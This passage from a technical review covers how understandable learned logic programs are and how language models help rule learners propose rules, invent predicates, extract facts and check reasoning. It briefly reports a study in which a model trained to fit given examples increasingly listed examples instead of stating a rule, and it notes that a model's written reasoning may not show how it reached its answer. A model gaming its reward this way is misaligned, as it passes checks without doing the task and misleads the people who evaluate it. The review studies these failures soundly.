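The trials of learned logic programs cover only a few kinds of people and problems. The participants were mostly online workers or students trained in logic, and in the sorting study 67 of the 79 had a college degree. Two studies also excluded people who started unusually well or badly. The tasks were puzzles with a handful of rules, learned from examples without errors. No trial gave doctors or chemists rules learned from real data in their own field, where people know more but the rules are longer and less reliable.

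Memory matters more in these trials than it would in many jobs. Island Game players must remember the strategy after a short lesson, while an official deciding on applications can consult written rules. A rule that is too long to learn may still help someone who can look it up, so the harm seen in the Island Game may not occur in such jobs.

These trials all taught people a correct rule or strategy and measured whether they could use it. Someone who oversees an automated system has to notice when the system is wrong, and people who do well at one of these tasks may not do well at the other. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations often make people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions are wrong.

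Newer studies of explanations in ordinary language, rather than logic, also give little reason to expect that explanations improve oversight. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI system with or without an explanation. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% did so with one, a difference that was not significant. Explanations improved decisions overall, but only because people followed more good advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise found that explanations did not change how often people relied on wrong advice, although people rated them as more useful than no explanation.

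High comprehensibility can be a disadvantage when a rule is wrong. The Osnabrück students would probably have found the non-recursive definition of an ancestor, which stops at grandparents, easier than the correct one. But a student who followed the simpler definition would deny that great-grandparents are ancestors, a mistake most people avoid without being given a rule.

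## What can language models and rule learners do for each other?

Users of a rule learner have to choose the predicates, write the language bias and type in the facts, and the search may still run out of time. Large language models can help with all of this because they can read ordinary text and write logic programs. But their output often contains mistakes, so researchers usually check it with conventional logic software.

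### Proposing the rules

*ALBI* keeps Popper's loop of generating, testing and constraining but has a language model write the candidates. The prompt contains the mode declarations, the background knowledge and all the examples, and it asks for three candidates. Prolog runs each one on the examples. If a candidate entails no negative example, its score is

$$100 + \lfloor 100 \times \text{share of positive examples covered} \rfloor$$

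and otherwise it is

$$\frac{F_1}{1 + \text{false positives}}$$

Suppose the task is `grandparent`, and one candidate is the rule for a mother's mother. It covers one of the seven positive examples and no negative ones, so it scores 114. A rule that covers all seven but also one negative example scores 0.47. ALBI therefore keeps the rule for a mother's mother, sets aside the example it covers and starts a new round for the other six. If even the best candidate entails a negative example, the next prompt includes that failure and some counterexamples. Once the rules fit every example, ALBI asks the model to simplify them.

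Popper and all three versions of ALBI solved all 30 benchmark tasks:

| System | Average rounds | Average seconds | Average rounds with anonymised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | 82 | not tested |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 334 | 2.6 |
| ALBI with GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1,632 | 1.9 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 398 | 2.5 |

ALBI usually needs only one or two rounds, but each takes much longer than one of Popper's. It needs less from the user because it doesn't use Popper's limits on the number of variables, conditions and rules. Unlike Popper, it isn't guaranteed to find a smallest solution, and it may find nothing even when a solution exists.

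The last column comes from a test of whether the models rely on names. A model can infer a lot about family trees from a predicate called `parent`, so the researchers replaced every predicate name with a code such as `p3`. The models still solved all 30 tasks, so they don't need the names, at least on problems of this size. But some solutions got longer. Gemini's rules for one game grew from 8 atoms to 18, and ALBI needed seven rules instead of two for one spatial puzzle. The test can't rule out that the models had seen these public tasks in training, because renaming leaves the structure of a task unchanged.

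"Solved" here means that the rules fit the examples given, but such rules can still be wrong. One task was to learn which memory locations a program's variables can refer to, and it had no negative examples. Gemini wrote the textbook solution. GPT-5.4 Pro also had a correct rule, but its simplification step made the rule incorrect. The incorrect rule still passed because there were no negative examples to test it against. Popper's solution relied on coincidences in the background facts and would fail on larger programs.

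Training a language model on such a test can make this problem worse. Helff and colleagues, who caught models listing trains instead of stating a rule, trained two copies of one model. They rewarded one copy whenever its answer fitted the given examples, and it listed trains more and more often. They rewarded the other only if its answer still worked after they renamed the trains, and it hardly ever listed them.

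Language models can also write much larger rule sets. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) gave models an empty file, 100 training examples, a solver and one hour to write rules that answer questions about images, such as whether a frisbee is yellow. The datasets supplied correct facts about each image, so the models didn't have to recognise anything. On questions about real photographs, 57 handwritten rules got 77.5% right. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 97.5%, but it wrote 343 rules. A person could still follow the proof of a single answer, but would need a long time to review the whole set.

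### Supplying the vocabulary

An expert normally chooses a rule learner's predicates. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025) uses language models instead. One model reads some sample texts and proposes predicates. Another looks for missing or redundant ones and sends the list back, up to five times. A third translates the texts into facts. MaxSynth, the version of Popper that tolerates errors, then learns the rules.

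They compared this with two methods in which a language model writes the hypothesis itself. In deciding whether shoes are suitable for business, one of these methods was more accurate, at 95% to 98% against about 88% for the rule learner. On Zendo, a task that depends on how several coloured pieces relate to one another, the rule learner reached 77% to 81%, depending on the language model, and the other two methods reached 47% to 73%. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, so these two methods would probably do better today.

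The texts also made the task easy. Yang and colleagues generated them from templates such as "made of leather" and "expensive in price", so the models mostly had to recover a vocabulary that was already in the templates.

Useful predicates are often not in the text at all. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, had language models invent them for poker hands. They disguised the hands as trains, with suits as shapes and ranks as load numbers, and the model they asked did not recognise the game. The background knowledge recorded only which cards a hand contains and each card's suit and rank. From this, Aleph learned none of the nine kinds of hand. For a pair, it would have to require two different cards, and it had no way to add that condition. A language model did so in an invented predicate (translated back into poker terms and slightly shortened):

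```
has_duplicate_rank(H) :- card(H, C), card(H, D), C != D,
                         rank(C, R), rank(D, R).
one_pair(H) :- has_duplicate_rank(H).
```

Aleph learned the `one_pair` rule once it had the predicate above it. Across seven language models, 58% of attempts succeeded without feedback, 73% when the models criticised their own predicates, and 80% when Prolog ran each predicate on the examples and returned the results. In one run, a model first guessed that the cards in a pair share a suit. Prolog's results showed that many negative examples also met this condition, and the model found the repeated rank on its next attempt.

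Predicates that were useful went into a pool for later tasks. Without the pool, the success rate fell from 80% to 67%. The pool helped most with poker hands that combine earlier ideas, such as a straight flush, but it made results slightly worse on the plain flush, probably because the extra predicates were a distraction.

### What a wrong name does to an explanation

Yu and colleagues rightly present these rules as easy to interpret, but some of the names are misleading. A hand with three kings also has a duplicate rank, so the system would classify it as one pair and explain that two of its cards have the same rank. The training data could not correct this because the negative examples for each hand came only from lower-ranked hands. Another invented predicate, `has_consecutive_ranks`, is false for 10, jack, queen, king and ace because the data counts an ace as 1. Aleph added a separate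 rule so that this hand still counts as a straight, but anyone who reuses the predicate because of its name will miss this hand.

Language models sometimes suggest a name that reverses a predicate's meaning. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, hid the names of predicates and had seven language models suggest new ones from the rules alone. One predicate meant "is a divisor of", but most of the models that answered took it to mean "is divisible by". A system that used the wrong name to explain a step could print "3 is divisible by 12" instead of "3 is a divisor of 12".

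A logic program runs the same way whatever its predicates are called, so a wrong name does not affect its predictions or the validity of its proofs, and accuracy tests cannot detect it. The name affects only what a reader believes about the program. A fluent name is more dangerous than `inv1` because a reader who sees `inv1` at least knows to look up the definition.

Gentili and colleagues had four language models grade the suggestions, and the models graded the reversed name higher than the right one, which fourteen human judges chose. Language models' grades were also a poor guide to explanations in the human trial on electrical circuits. But the human judges misjudged some names too. For one family relation, 8 of the 14 gave full or half marks to the incorrect name "ancestor".

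The models in this study are old, and newer ones would probably get "divisor" right, but their performance on specialist concepts is harder to predict. The researchers could not tell whether the names suggested for rules about chemical structures were good, and said that a chemist would have to decide. A quick way to check a name without reading the predicate's definition is to list some cases in which the predicate holds and read each one aloud using the name. This would immediately catch an error such as "3 is divisible by 12".

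### Extracting facts from reports

*World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) used language models to turn accident reports into facts, and Popper to learn when aircraft at an airport are in danger of colliding. The positive examples came from 300 reports of crashes and incidents. The negative examples came from maps of routine traffic, and a model that can process images turned these maps into facts. Experts fixed the vocabulary in advance, with predicates such as `landing_runway`.

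Models misread some reports, so the system filters the facts in four stages:

1. It checks that each set of extracted facts is well formed and makes sense, and discards a report after three failed attempts.
2. It pairs each report with one routine scene and runs Popper on the pair. If no rule separates the two, it discards the pair.
3. It adds the remaining pairs one at a time. A pair stays only if Popper can still find rules that fit everything accepted so far. Otherwise the system removes some of the pair's examples, or the whole pair.
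4. It deletes any rule that covers less than a fifth as many positive examples as the strongest rule.

Fifteen rules remained. One of them, with clearer variable names, is:

```
collision(A, B) :- landing_runway(B, R), cross_runway(A, R).
```

It warns of a collision if one aircraft crosses a runway on which another is landing.

The researchers tested the rules on 38 scenarios, 28 of them real, with 44 dangerous pairs of aircraft or vehicles and 44 safe ones. The rules found 39 of the dangerous pairs and raised no false alarms, for an F1 of 94.0%. Running Popper once on all the extracted facts, without stages 2 and 3, gave an F1 of 50.8%, so the filtering matters. GPT-4o scored 70.4% when it wrote rules directly from the reports, but it is an old model and did not receive the routine traffic data, so its score is weak evidence of what current models could do alone.

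With only 44 safe cases, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6%. People also wrote the facts for the test scenarios by hand. A system that had to extract the facts for each new case would make further mistakes, as image detectors do, and this test doesn't measure them.

The filters check whether the facts agree with one another, not whether they are true. If the language model misreads a phrase the same way in every report, the mistake will survive. The filters can also discard something true. Stage 3 treats whatever it accepted earlier as correct, so it may reject an accurate report that conflicts with an inaccurate one. Stage 4 removes rare patterns. If the strongest rule covers 100 examples, a rule that covers 19 is deleted, even if it describes a real way for aircraft to collide. Wang and colleagues prove that deleting rules can't add false alarms on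 the training data, but in aviation missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

### Checking a language model's reasoning

Learned rules can also help language models. In Chen and Ma's experiment with family stories, a program used learned rules to combine facts that a language model had extracted. In their main method, the language model itself writes out the reasoning, and the rules check each step.

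The rules form a table of facts such as

```
compose(father, mother, grandfather)
```

which means that the father of somebody's mother is that person's grandfather. Suppose a language model reads a story about Clara's family and writes:

1. Adam is Clara's father. (stated in the story)
2. Clara is Gus's mother. (stated in the story)
3. Adam is Gus's father. (inferred from 1 and 2)

The checker looks up "father" followed by "mother" and finds "grandfather", so it marks step 3 as wrong. It changes the step to "Adam is Gus's grandfather", deletes everything after it and has the model continue from there. It repeats this until it finds no more errors, and then the model gives its final answer.

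The gains were largest on the longest chains, those with 8 to 10 links:

| Correct answers | Model alone | Program combines the facts | Rules check the model's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 19% | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 19% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 14% | 42% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 70% | 75% |

On chains of two or three links, checking did about as well as letting the program combine the facts, except with LLaMA, where checking did better. On long chains, the advantage of checking for the two large models was only about five points, similar to the variation between test runs.

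The checker also sorts errors by type. The small models most often combined two relations wrongly, as in step 3. About three quarters of the errors by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came from getting the direction of a relation wrong. For example, if Gus is Clara's son in a story, the model has to turn this into "Clara is Gus's mother" before it can apply a step like those in the table. These models can work out who a mother's father is, but they sometimes fail to reverse the relation first.

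Even with checking, GPT-5.4 got a quarter of the longest chains wrong. The checker leaves a step unchanged if its pair of relations is not in the table, and a chain of valid steps gives a wrong answer if it starts from a misread fact. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra attempts. Chen and Ma did not test a model that retried without the checker.

Rule learning contributes less than it seems to. Popper could learn only single rows of the table, so learning that a father's sister is an aunt did not help it with a mother's sister, and Chen and Ma had to fill in the missing rows. For family relations, somebody could write the whole table by hand. Learning the table would be more valuable in a field where nobody has written down the valid steps, but the table would also be harder to check there. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) avoids this difficulty by training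 language models to write proofs in formal logic, whose valid steps are already known.

The table describes which steps are valid in reasoning about families. If every step passes, a reader knows that the conclusion follows from the facts listed at the top, which is useful no matter who or what wrote the steps. Passing the check doesn't show how the language model arrived at its answer. The model may have guessed "grandfather" from the wording of the story and then written steps that lead there. Chen and Ma acknowledge this possibility, but point out that correcting the steps often corrected the answer, so the written reasoning must have had some influence on it. But that evidence comes from chains that the checker changed, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model used the chains that passed unchanged.

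Similarly, ALBI's rules can explain their own predictions, but not why the language model proposed them.
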